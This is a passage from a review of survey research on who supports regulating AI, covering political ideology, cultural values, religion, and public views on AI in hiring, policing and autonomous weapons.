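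The figures for support for using AI are harder to interpret. Removing the values seems to make almost no difference, but the reduced model still included expected benefit, which carries much of the values' influence. In the full model, about half of the total effect of values and personal characteristics on support for use ran through expected benefit. The 47% is also odd, because when the researchers removed the paths from expected benefit instead, the variance explained in support for use rose to 77%, though removing a predictor would normally lower it. They advise caution about this figure.

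The same change barely affected the result for government regulation, which fell from 20% to 19%. Whether people expected to gain from AI did little to predict whether they wanted the government to regulate it.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concluded that support for governing AI depends more on "broader regulatory preferences such as political orientation and individualism". Conservatives supported government regulation less than liberals did. The conclusion implies that individualists were also less supportive, as cultural theory predicts, but the researchers do not state this outright in the article's discussion. They also do not state there whether egalitarians wanted more or less regulation.

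Even a strong link between individualism and opposition to AI regulation would be partly circular, because individualism overlaps with opposition to regulation in general. It would still show that people apply their general view of government to AI instead of treating it as a special case.

Comparing the students with the public gives a rough check on the theory. The students were about half a standard deviation less individualistic and somewhat more egalitarian, so if the theory is right, they should have wanted more regulation. Their support for careful management was 0.28 points higher on the five-point scale, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation. The students were also younger, richer, more liberal and less skeptical of technology, and some of these differences may have canceled out the effect of their values.

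### Surprises about egalitarians and conservatives

Individualists were more supportive of using AI, in line with earlier research on other technologies. Egalitarians were also more supportive, which contradicts the theory's second prediction. Both groups were more likely than others to expect AI to benefit them personally.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that egalitarians may hope automated systems will weaken hierarchies they dislike. An egalitarian who thinks loan officers are prejudiced could see a computer as an improvement. If so, they noted, the public was moving in the opposite direction from AI developers, who were increasingly worried about bias in automated decisions. The survey's date may also matter. It introduced AI with examples such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and predicting what people will buy online, which gave egalitarians less to object to than if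 they had been thinking, as they might today, of job losses and a few hugely valuable companies.

How the survey measured values may also have contributed. In two small pilot surveys, a version with statements both for and against each value gave unreliable results, so the final survey kept only statements in favor. Someone who agrees with almost any statement would therefore score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and might also express support for AI. Risk-averse people were also more favorable to AI, which is hard to explain otherwise. But techno-skeptics, who answered questions in the same format, were less favorable to AI, and the main results changed little when the researchers dropped the least attentive respondents.

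Conservatives expected less benefit from AI and were warier of using it, yet they were also less willing to have the government regulate it, perhaps because some trust the government even less than they trust AI. Older people showed the same pattern of attitudes. City dwellers and people with higher incomes were more supportive of both using AI and regulating it. Assuming that people who dislike AI want the government to restrict it would therefore misjudge all of these groups.

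O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also asked about six uses of AI: predictive policing, automating work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalized content and autonomous weapons. Each adult saw three, with short descriptions of the benefits and concerns. Those who saw predictive policing read that AI could help departments decide where to send officers, but that critics thought it simply increased arrests in minority neighborhoods.

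Conservatives and older people were warier of AI in general but more supportive than others of two of these uses, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. This is most likely because they were judging the police and the armed forces more than the software. A question about "AI" in general therefore misses that the political divide on these two uses is the reverse of the divide on most others. The public also supported government regulation more for weapons and crime prediction than for most other uses.

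The results for egalitarians were unexpected here too. Among the public, egalitarians were more supportive of autonomous weapons than other people were, while among the students they were less supportive. The researchers think the campaign against such weapons had persuaded people in the AI field but had not reached the public, who may have been responding to being told in the description that the weapons put fewer service members in danger. The researchers had not committed to this comparison before seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

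### Left-right ideology in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that ideology played almost no role in support for AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States.

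In a conjoint experiment, each respondent then compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might compare a national plan written by the government to promote innovation with an international safety code written by companies.

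People cared most about safety, choosing proposals aimed at it about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. They preferred governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each. The preference for safety was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, and neither of these last two is clearly different from zero.

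Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions on economic policy. They asked whether incomes should be more equal or depend more on individual effort, whether businesses should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments should provide for people or people should provide for themselves. They averaged the answers and divided respondents into left, center and right.

With other characteristics held constant, people on the left scored 0.09 points higher than the center on whether AI requires regulation, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk to society scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity.

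The comparison adjusted for people's perception of AI risk and their trust in technology firms, which could hide part of ideology's effect if ideology works through either one. For example, being on the left might make people distrust technology firms, and that distrust might make them want regulation. But even before any adjustment, the correlation between ideology and support for regulation was only 0.02, so ideology explained less than 0.1% of the variance in support.

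Ideology made little difference in the experiment either. Before collecting the data, Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would more strongly prefer government regulation to self-regulation by firms. The results gave this prediction "only limited support".

### European evidence

Europeans on the left and right differ slightly over who should regulate AI. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) analyzed the answers of 7,855 people in ten European countries to the November 2019 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll. Asked how to ensure that companies develop AI ethically, 58% said public policy intervention was needed and 18% said the industry could deal with the issues itself.

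Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 9 (right). The odds of choosing public intervention fell by about 4% with each step to the right, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Over the eight steps across the scale, the odds fell by 29% (0.958⁸ = 0.71). For an otherwise average respondent, the chance of choosing public intervention fell from roughly 63% at the far left to 54% at the far right. Support for leaving matters to the industry rose from about 16% to 20% over the same range.

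These differences match the direction cultural theory predicts, and concern about equality may partly explain them. People on the right were less likely to worry that AI could discriminate by age, gender, race or nationality, and people who did worry about this had about twice the odds of wanting public intervention. When Wilczek and colleagues accounted for this worry, the association between ideology and support for intervention shrank by about a quarter. The other worries they studied could not have had the same effect, because people on the right were slightly more likely to fear that AI would leave nobody to complain to or make it unclear who was responsible for an accident.

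This also suggests how egalitarians could favor AI in the American survey without entirely contradicting the theory. A person can welcome software that screens job applicants, because human recruiters discriminate, and still want the state to check that the software doesn't discriminate.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found a link between politics and views on regulating AI in Germany, the only country it covered. It reanalyzed a telephone survey, commissioned by the German government in June 2023, that asked 1,506 people whether there should be legal requirements for AI. The paper used a Bayesian network, which shows which answers depend directly on which others and attaches probabilities to each link. For example, if voting intention and views on AI law were related only because older and younger people differ on both, the network should show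 links from age to each of them but none between the two.

Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, which Cremaschi and colleagues measured by whether people intended to vote for a party of the left or the right. It also depended on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The second result is less informative because the two questions largely measure the same opinion. Voting intention reflects party loyalty as well as ideology, so the German result is closer to the American findings on party than to the findings from Lundgren and Tallberg's economic scale.

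### Explanations for the conflicting results

The 2021 American study and the 2025 seven-country study differ in nearly every respect, so their conclusions contradict each other less directly than they appear to.

| | O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April to May 2021 | December 2025 |
| Main sample | 3,524 American adults | 14,239 adults in seven countries |
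| Political measures | Individualism, egalitarianism and a liberal-conservative scale | Three questions on economic policy |
| Question on regulation | Should the government regulate AI? | Does AI require regulation? |
| Result | Four values, two of them political, add about 12 points to the variance explained | Ideology explains almost nothing |

The range of countries is probably the most important difference. Lundgren and Tallberg reported the effect of ideology only for all seven countries combined, and Americans made up just 14% of the sample. If left and right were half a point apart in the United States and identical everywhere else, the gap in the combined sample would be only about 0.07 points (0.5 × 0.14). They found a gap of 0.13 points, so there could still be a substantial divide between left and right among Americans.

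Other evidence also suggests that the same values have different effects in different places. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used data on 40,960 people in 24 national samples of the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to study what predicts whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the strongest in every country. Views on redistribution and personal choice predicted this opinion only among some kinds of people, and the link between liberal views on personal choice and opinions of AI differed between groups of countries. An average over many countries could hide such effects. However, a person who thinks AI is good for humanity may still want it regulated.

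The wording of the regulation questions probably explains some of the conflict too. Lundgren and Tallberg's question did not specify who would regulate AI, so a conservative could agree with it while imagining standards written by the industry. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues specified the government, and the American public supported government regulation noticeably less than it supported careful management. The European survey also made people think about who should act, and it found a left-right difference. But wording cannot explain all of the conflict, because Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did specify governments and firms, and left and right still differed only modestly.

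The timing of the surveys may also matter, since ChatGPT appeared between them. In 2021, older Americans were less supportive of government regulation than younger ones, whereas in the 2025 survey, people aged 65 and over scored 0.6 points higher than those under 35 on whether AI requires regulation. This reversal suggests that the surveys differed in more than how they measured ideology, since the choice of ideology scale could not have caused it. Differences in country or question wording could have.

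That choice is the least convincing explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg's question about equal incomes comes close to egalitarianism, and their question about whether people should provide for themselves comes close to individualism. If those values strongly influenced support for AI regulation everywhere, the economic scale should have detected their influence. The scale leaves out everything else that Americans mean by "conservative", including religion, social issues and loyalty to the Republican Party. If conservatives resist AI regulation mainly for those reasons, their resistance would show up on the liberal-conservative scale but not on the economic one.

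The two studies are also more alike than the table suggests, because two of the four values in the American model, techno-skepticism and risk aversion, resemble the perception of AI as risky that mattered so much in the seven-country survey. Attitudes to technology and risk may have mattered most in 2021 as well, with individualism and egalitarianism contributing only a few of the 12 points.

Parties may not have given people much guidance on AI yet. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. Yet in late 2024, among 3,304 Americans, Germans and Italians whom the researchers had shown no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Voters who have never heard a left-wing or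 right-wing position on AI have to work one out from general principles, which most people don't do.

### Libertarians and the individualism scale

None of these surveys asked people whether they identified as libertarians, and the individualism scale may measure enthusiasm for technology and business more than distrust of the state. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that cultural values generally affected support for AI in the same direction across the six uses, and that individualists tended to be favorable. But two of those uses, predictive policing and autonomous weapons, would give the state more power over people, which should especially worry libertarians.

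Attitudes to innovation come closer to how many libertarians talk about technology. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed a large sample of American adults and found that their views on precaution and unrestricted innovation were among the main correlates of their concern about AI, along with trust in science and experience of using chatbots. But concern only weakly predicts views on regulation. Conservatives in 2021, for example, were wary of AI but reluctant to regulate it.

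Libertarians and conservatives both have reasons to oppose regulating AI companies, so their answers to a question about it should be hard to tell apart. Their answers about predictive policing should differ, because conservatives in 2021 supported it more than other people did.

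## Do religious people want tighter limits on AI?

It is hard to say whether religious people want tighter limits on AI, because researchers have mostly asked about their fears or use of AI, not about regulation. In Chile and the United States, people who are more devout tend to view AI more negatively. But Americans who often pray and attend services are more likely to ask a chatbot for moral advice, even though Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle.

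### Religion and support for regulation

At least 48% of American Christians think the government has done too little to regulate AI, judging from national figures. About 62% of American adults are Christian, and in the summer of 2026, 68% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. Even if all of the 38% who are not Christian gave that answer, the remaining 30 points must have come from Christians, which is 48% of them (30 / 62). The true figure is probably closer to 68%, since many non-Christians must have given other answers.

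Comparing one religious group with another is harder, because the difference may come from party. Most white evangelicals vote Republican, and most Black Protestants vote Democratic. Suppose one church is 80% Republican and 20% Democratic, and another is the reverse. If members answered the Annenberg center's spring question like the average supporter of their party, 58% of the mostly Republican church would say the government had done too little (0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 77), compared with 72% of the mostly Democratic one. A pollster who ignored party would find a 14-point gap between the churches that had nothing to do with their religious beliefs.

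### Religion and worry about AI

In September 2025, Lifeway Research, which studies American churches, asked 1,200 Protestant churchgoers about AI's influence on Christianity. According to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity*, 61% were concerned, including 67% of those with evangelical beliefs and 55% of those without. Fewer objected to pastors using AI to help prepare sermons, with 43% opposed and 44% in favor. Someone can worry about AI's effect on the church without having a view on whether the government should license AI companies.

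Christians are not necessarily more hostile to AI than non-believers. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians' feelings about AI were moderate and, on balance, slightly positive, while non-believers' feelings were the most varied and intense. Comparing averages would miss this difference, because a group containing both enthusiasts and alarmed people can have the same average as a uniformly lukewarm one.

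Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, took politics into account and found that religion made little difference to how much people worried about AI. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the researchers asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern from 0 to 4 about 16 possible problems with AI, from job losses to weaponized drones. They averaged each person's ratings and tried to predict the result from 12 traits, including age, education, income, religiosity, spirituality and three measures of how conservative or progressive people were. Together the traits explained 8% of the variance in concern. Even that is probably too high, because 12 traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% by chance in a sample this small.

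Only two of the traits made a noticeable difference. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned than less spiritual ones. Religiosity had no significant effect. But spirituality and religiosity overlap, and the analysis in effect compared more and less religious people who were equally spiritual. If going to church makes people more spiritual and spirituality makes them worry about AI, the results would show an effect only for spirituality.

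The researchers also looked at each concern separately, without adjusting for other traits. More spiritual people worried more about autonomous weapons (a correlation of 0.25), relationships with AI companions (0.21), superintelligence (0.20) and the possibility that AI systems could suffer (0.16). More religious people worried more about these relationships (0.19) and AI suffering (0.16). There were 192 possible correlations (12 traits times 16 concerns), but in a sample of this size chance alone would produce fewer than one above 0.15, so most of these links are probably real. They are weak, though, and the strongest accounts for about 6% of the variance (0.25²).

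*God or the Machine?* (2026) found a clearer link between religiosity and negative views of AI. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. In a second survey, of 411 religious Americans, the more devout were more likely to see AI as a threat. The researchers tested whether this was because devout people had less progressive moral views, believed that God created humans in his own image, or objected to "playing God". They concluded that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may help explain the link. The American survey covered only religious people, so it could not show whether they were more worried than people with no religion.

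The two studies may disagree because they measured different worries. Clearer Thinking's average included worries about scams, plagiarism and low-quality online content, and religious people have no obvious reason to mind these more than others do. A question about whether AI threatens humanity's place in the world relates much more closely to what many religions teach.

### Seeking moral advice from AI

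Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that Americans who prayed and attended religious services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. They surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and 347 in September, with samples balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. They measured both religious practice and requests for moral advice on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

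Religious practice and advice-seeking had a correlation of 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September, so religious practice explained about 10% of the variance in advice-seeking. The link held after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and political orientation. In both surveys, each additional point of religious practice went with 0.3 more points of advice-seeking. Someone who prays and attends services every day would therefore be expected to score 1.8 points higher (6 × 0.3) than someone who never does either. How religious people said they were also predicted advice-seeking, but less strongly.

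To find out why, Zheng and colleagues split the association into parts. In March, before adjustment for age and the other characteristics, each additional point of religious practice was associated with 0.32 more points of advice-seeking. A general habit of seeking moral advice, measured with 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, accounted for 0.23 of this. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for another 0.07, and almost nothing was left over. In September, the total was 0.36, of which the habit accounted for 0.16 and the belief for 0.08.

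A habit of asking for advice is a plausible explanation, since someone used to taking moral problems to other people may also take them to a chatbot. The evidence about authority is weaker, because in September religious practice no longer predicted belief in chatbots' authority after adjustment for politics, age and the other characteristics. The apparent habit could also come partly from how people answer surveys, since those who tend to pick high numbers on any frequency scale would appear to pray more, seek more advice and use chatbots more. The findings mostly concern Christians, who made up more than half of each sample. Each sample included only four Muslims and four Jews.

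Other polls suggest that many Christians accept AI in their religious lives. In a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults by the Barna Group, a Christian research organization, 48% of practicing Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily's *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth*. Americans as a whole seem much less open to the idea. In a Pew Research Center survey described in Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025), 73% wanted AI kept out of religious advice altogether. The two results are only loosely comparable, because people may trust themselves to use a chatbot sensibly and still not want it advising everyone else.

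None of this shows that religious people oppose regulating AI. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot every evening whether she treated her children fairly has more reason than most people to care how its makers trained it to answer.

### Experiments on thinking about God

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a religion, but they can remind a randomly chosen half of them of God. Karataş and Cutright (2023) used such reminders in eight experiments with 2,462 people, reported in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes some of the methods. In one experiment, people wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers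 compared how willing people were to follow recommendations from AI and from humans on matters such as films, mutual funds and dental procedures.

People reminded of God relied less on human advisers and were more willing to consider AI, though they did not come to prefer it. Cutright, a marketing professor at Duke, said that people usually strongly prefer human advice and that thinking about God brought them closer to an even split.

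Karataş and Cutright's explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small and therefore more aware that humans make mistakes, which weakens their usual preference for human advisers over AI. They also considered whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, but found no support for this. In data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, they found a matching pattern in the use of robo-advisors, programs that give automated investment advice. Unlike the experiments, these data cannot rule out other differences between religious and less religious people.

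Reminding people of God had small effects on their choices. The blog post *Preregistration Is No Panacea* gives correlations of about 0.11 to 0.19, so the reminders explained between 1% and 4% of the variance.

These effects also failed to appear when other researchers tested for them. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely followed the original procedures to repeat the five experiments that had been run online, with 4,143 participants compared with 1,531 in the originals. According to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, the effect was not statistically different from zero, with listed correlations between 0.00 and 0.03. With about 830 people, each experiment had about a 90% chance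 of detecting a real correlation of 0.11, so missing it repeatedly would be very unlikely.

Karataş and Cutright responded in *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024) that the effect might depend on how people already felt about AI and on how well participants followed the instructions to think about God. Attitudes may well have changed, since people saw far more AI-generated content after the original experiments. But if that is why the effect disappeared, the original finding no longer describes how people think. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, including one of the two that tested the role of feeling small. They could not say why the results differed, and concluded only that the evidence was weaker than the original paper suggested.

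Japanese researchers found evidence for only the first step of the proposed mechanism. In *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, people who wrote about God felt smaller than people who wrote about their daily activities, but they did not see humans as more flawed or view AI more favorably. The two studies had only 168 and 120 participants, so each had about a 50% chance or less of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

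Exposure to AI may also make people less religious. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three recent advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about other sciences did. If using AI at work has a similar effect, some people will become both less religious and more comfortable with AI. Surveys like the Chilean one would then find that religious people are more anxious about AI, even if religion didn't cause the anxiety.

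### Religious arguments for limiting and accepting AI

The Vatican set out its position on AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025. The document starts from the Catholic belief that a human being is a unity of body and soul, made in God's image. On this view, intelligence includes love, moral judgment and the search for truth, so a machine that performs tasks well is a product of human intelligence, not another form of it. The Vatican concludes that humans must stay responsible for what AI does and that the law should hold them accountable for it. It is strictest about weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and repeats Pope Francis' call to prohibit their use.

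A second Catholic concern is idolatry. *Antiqua et Nova* warns people against putting something they have made in God's place, and suggests that AI could be more tempting than the silent idols of the Bible because it appears to speak. People can feel strongly about this. Zheng and colleagues note that when Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024, a public backlash led the website to remove its clerical title within two days.

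Pope Leo XIV has particularly emphasized work. In May 2025 he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who defended workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. He said AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that AI can leave workers with fewer skills and expose them to automated surveillance.

These arguments support different kinds of limits. If only a being with a soul can make moral judgments, no machine should decide whom to kill, however well it performs. But the same belief could make superintelligence seem less alarming, since a machine without a soul could never truly rival a human. Concern about work is a reason for labor laws. Idolatry is mainly a danger for believers to avoid in their own lives, and few would expect regulators to prevent it.

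Christian leaders also have reasons to accept AI. *Antiqua et Nova* treats technology as a proper use of the abilities God gave people. In a 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, rejected both uncritical embrace of AI and fear of it. The resolution called on leaders in government, industry and the church to develop, regulate and use AI with great care. It also said that people's value comes from being made in God's image, not from what they contribute to society, which implies that workers replaced by AI lose none of their worth.

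In May 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Trump supporting the rapid development of AI tools that could cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposing autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Their position is much narrower than opposition to AI in general, and closer to the conditional ban that more than 80% of both parties' voters supported in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

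Jewish tradition includes a more relaxed view of "playing God". In a story in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, the scholar Rava creates an artificial man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him. When the man cannot answer, Zeira realizes what he is and returns him to dust. The text does not condemn Rava, and it introduces the story by saying that righteous people could create a world if they wished. Centuries later, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi decided that such a being could not count toward the ten people needed for communal prayer. The story suggests that creating an artificial being can be permissible even if it lacks the standing of a person.

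In 2024, leaders from Buddhism, Hinduism, Islam, Judaism and other faiths met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed set of principles under which AI should be transparent, impartial and accountable to humans. These principles are too broad to settle whether governments should slow AI development or ban any part of it.

### Agreement between believers and their leaders

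Believers' answers match some of their leaders' concerns but not others, and the match is clearest on relationships. *Antiqua et Nova* warns against treating AI as a person or using it as a substitute for human company, and in Clearer Thinking's survey, more religious people were more worried about AI relationships. More spiritual people were also more worried about autonomous weapons, which fits the Vatican's position, but religiosity had no comparable link with that worry.

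The survey results match the pope's concerns less closely on work. He has made labor one of his main reasons for concern about AI, but neither religiosity nor spirituality had a correlation above 0.15 with worry about job losses or inequality. This may be because people who are not religious worry about their jobs too. The survey also covered all faiths, so it could not show whether Catholics in particular had taken up his concern.

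Religious people were also slightly more worried that AI systems could suffer, which is surprising if their churches teach that only humans have the kind of soul that makes someone a person. This may be because they find it easier to imagine a mind without a human body. In Zheng and colleagues' September survey, people who prayed and attended services more often were more likely to attribute human qualities to chatbots, even after adjusting for age, education and politics.

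The sharpest mismatch is over moral advice. The pope warns against relying on AI as an oracle, yet Zheng and colleagues found that the Americans who pray and worship most also consult it most often about right and wrong. They may not see a conflict, because asking a chatbot for an opinion is different from obeying it. The study did not measure whether people followed the advice.

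## Who is willing to let AI make important decisions?

Fewer than one in ten Americans would let an AI system decide on its own who gets a job, a loan or parole. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, which also covered college admission and priority for medical procedures. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. People were more willing to let AI assist a human than decide alone, and 34% would accept its help with hiring and 26% with parole.

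Doubts about accuracy can't fully explain this reluctance. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people what they would rely on if AI were proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

Few people would let AI decide alone, so the parties cannot be far apart on it. Suppose the public were split evenly between two parties and 10% of it would let AI decide parole cases. Even if all of those people belonged to the same party, the gap would be only 20 points. Political differences can be larger when a question leaves the human's role open or names the institution that would use the AI.

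### Conservatism and aversion to AI in 2021

Castelo and Ward (2021) argued in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* that conservatives are less willing to rely on AI because they see it as riskier. In the first of five online studies, 400 people rated how risky it was to rely on AI to diagnose diseases and drive cars, and how comfortable they would be doing so. They also rated how socially conservative they were. All the scales ran from 0 to 100.

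More conservative people were less comfortable with medical AI and driverless cars. After adjustment for age, gender, income and education, people who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher on conservatism were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with medical AI and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars. These effects are small. Conservatism alone explained 1% of the variance in comfort with medical AI and 4% for driverless cars. Women were also less comfortable than men, scoring about 10 points lower.

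If perceived risk explains the link between conservatism and discomfort with relying on AI, conservatism should make little difference among people who see the same amount of risk. Castelo and Ward found this, but the test is weak because calling a driverless car risky is nearly the same answer as saying you'd be uncomfortable relying on one.

Their explanation also implies that conservatives should not mind AI doing trivial things. In a test of this, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, which a separate group had rated by how serious the consequences were. Conservatism predicted slightly lower trust for consequential tasks such as flying a plane (a coefficient of -0.04) and had no detectable effect for inconsequential ones such as recommending music (-0.01). Even the effect for consequential tasks is less certain than it looks, because the reported margins of error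 seem to come from an analysis that treated all 11,259 ratings (27 × 417) as independent, although each person gave 27 of them.

A third study, of 502 people, provides better evidence because it assigned the AI's task at random. More conservative people saw more risk in AI driving a car (0.27) but not in AI recommending music (0.04).

Castelo and Ward then tried to increase conservatives' support for AI in healthcare. They told some conservatives that it would reduce disease, continue an American tradition of innovation and serve a patriotic duty to keep the country healthy. Others read that it would make care fairer. Support was almost identical in the two groups. The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out a simpler explanation, that conservatives may have disliked the companies building AI, such as Google and Facebook, because they saw them as liberal.

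### Later research on everyday uses

Later studies have found small or even opposite political differences. NatCen, a social research institute, reviewed several of them in a 2025 chapter of its British Social Attitudes series. The chapter described the relationship between political attitudes and views on self-driving vehicles and AI assistants as small but statistically significant.

Conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept AI recommendations for films, music and recipes, according to a series of studies described by Dolan (2025) in *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds*. This is compatible with what Castelo and Ward found about cars and medicine, where mistakes can kill. But it counts against the idea that conservatives dislike machines as such, since that dislike should make them at least slightly less receptive to film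 recommendations too.

Conservatives may instead object to particular innovations on moral grounds. University College Dublin's *Conservatives less accepting of new technology due to traditional morals* (2024) describes research in which conservatives were more opposed to innovations they saw as impure or as a threat to tradition or social order. A program that raises children might pose such a threat, unlike one that suggests recipes.

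### Police use of AI

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues tested whether people's views of an AI tool depend on who uses it and on whom. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they asked 4,198 Americans to imagine a law enforcement agency adopting one. They randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, and whether the tool would predict where crime was likely or search case records for misconduct by officers. Some people also read that the agency lacked the expertise to use the tool fully. Everyone read that critics thought such tools made errors and could violate privacy.

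Strong Democrats were more supportive than strong Republicans of using AI both to predict crime and to detect misconduct by officers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average support was 2.99 for crime prediction, compared with 2.70 among strong Republicans, and 3.08 for detecting misconduct, compared with 2.58. The researchers had expected Republicans to be keener than Democrats on crime prediction. Republicans did prefer it to detecting misconduct, while Democrats leaned the other way.

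This is surprising because Democrats felt about 16 points cooler toward the police on a 100-point scale. People who distrust the police would normally hesitate to give them a new power, particularly one that critics say could lead to over-policing of Black neighborhoods. Still, strong Democrats were not very enthusiastic, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale.

Schiff and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Democrats at the time were more favorable to AI in general, which may have outweighed their doubts about the police. Ordinary Democrats may not have shared the objections to predictive policing, which came mostly from academics and campaigners. Or Democrats may have thought a biased program was better than a biased officer. If so, distrust of the police would be a reason to support the tool, and the Democrats who liked the police least should have supported it most.

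Asking about the FBI may also have affected the result, because the averages combine people who read about the FBI with people who read about a sheriff. Republicans trusted a sheriff far more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.64 points (0.58 among strong Republicans), while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less, by 0.09 points. Republicans also supported the sheriff's plans more than the FBI's, so their support might have come closer to Democrats' support, or exceeded it, if everyone had read about a sheriff. This could help explain why O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in the same year that conservatives supported predictive policing more than other people did.

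Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so Republicans may have been thinking of an official from their own party. Expertise had no detectable effect, though it ought to matter more. Agencies that admitted they could not yet use the tool properly got about as much support as agencies that made no such admission.

### Military AI

Republicans are much more comfortable than Democrats with AI weapons, but voters in both parties largely agree that a human should decide whether to kill. In a March 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 52% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. At least nine in ten in each party said a human should have to make the final decision about a strike that could kill people.

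If 52% of Republicans are comfortable with autonomous weapons and at least 90% want a human to make the final decision, then at least 42% (52 + 90 − 100) hold both views, or about four-fifths of those who are comfortable. They may be picturing a drone that finds its own way to a target and waits for permission to fire. Comfort with "autonomous weapons" is therefore a poor measure of willingness to let AI decide whom to kill.

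Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found the same pattern among 1,976 adults surveyed in February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The table compares its results with those from Fox News and a 2025 University of Maryland survey, ordered from the smallest partisan gap to the largest.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81% | 81% |
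| University of Maryland, July to August 2025 | The US should work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | Mass surveillance using AI is too dangerous | 63% | 45% |
| Morning Consult, February 2026 | The US should develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 16% | 35% |
| Fox News, March 2026 | Comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons | 27% | 52% |
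| Morning Consult, February 2026 | The government should be able to use emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 28% | 54% |

The treaty may have united the parties because it would also bind other countries. Respondents also read briefings and the best arguments on each side before answering. Opinion on AI weapons depends partly on whether rivals have them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reported a 2025 Gallup survey in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% were opposed. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had built them first, support rose to 53%. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that 44% of Republicans expected AI to be good for national security, compared with 31% of Democrats.

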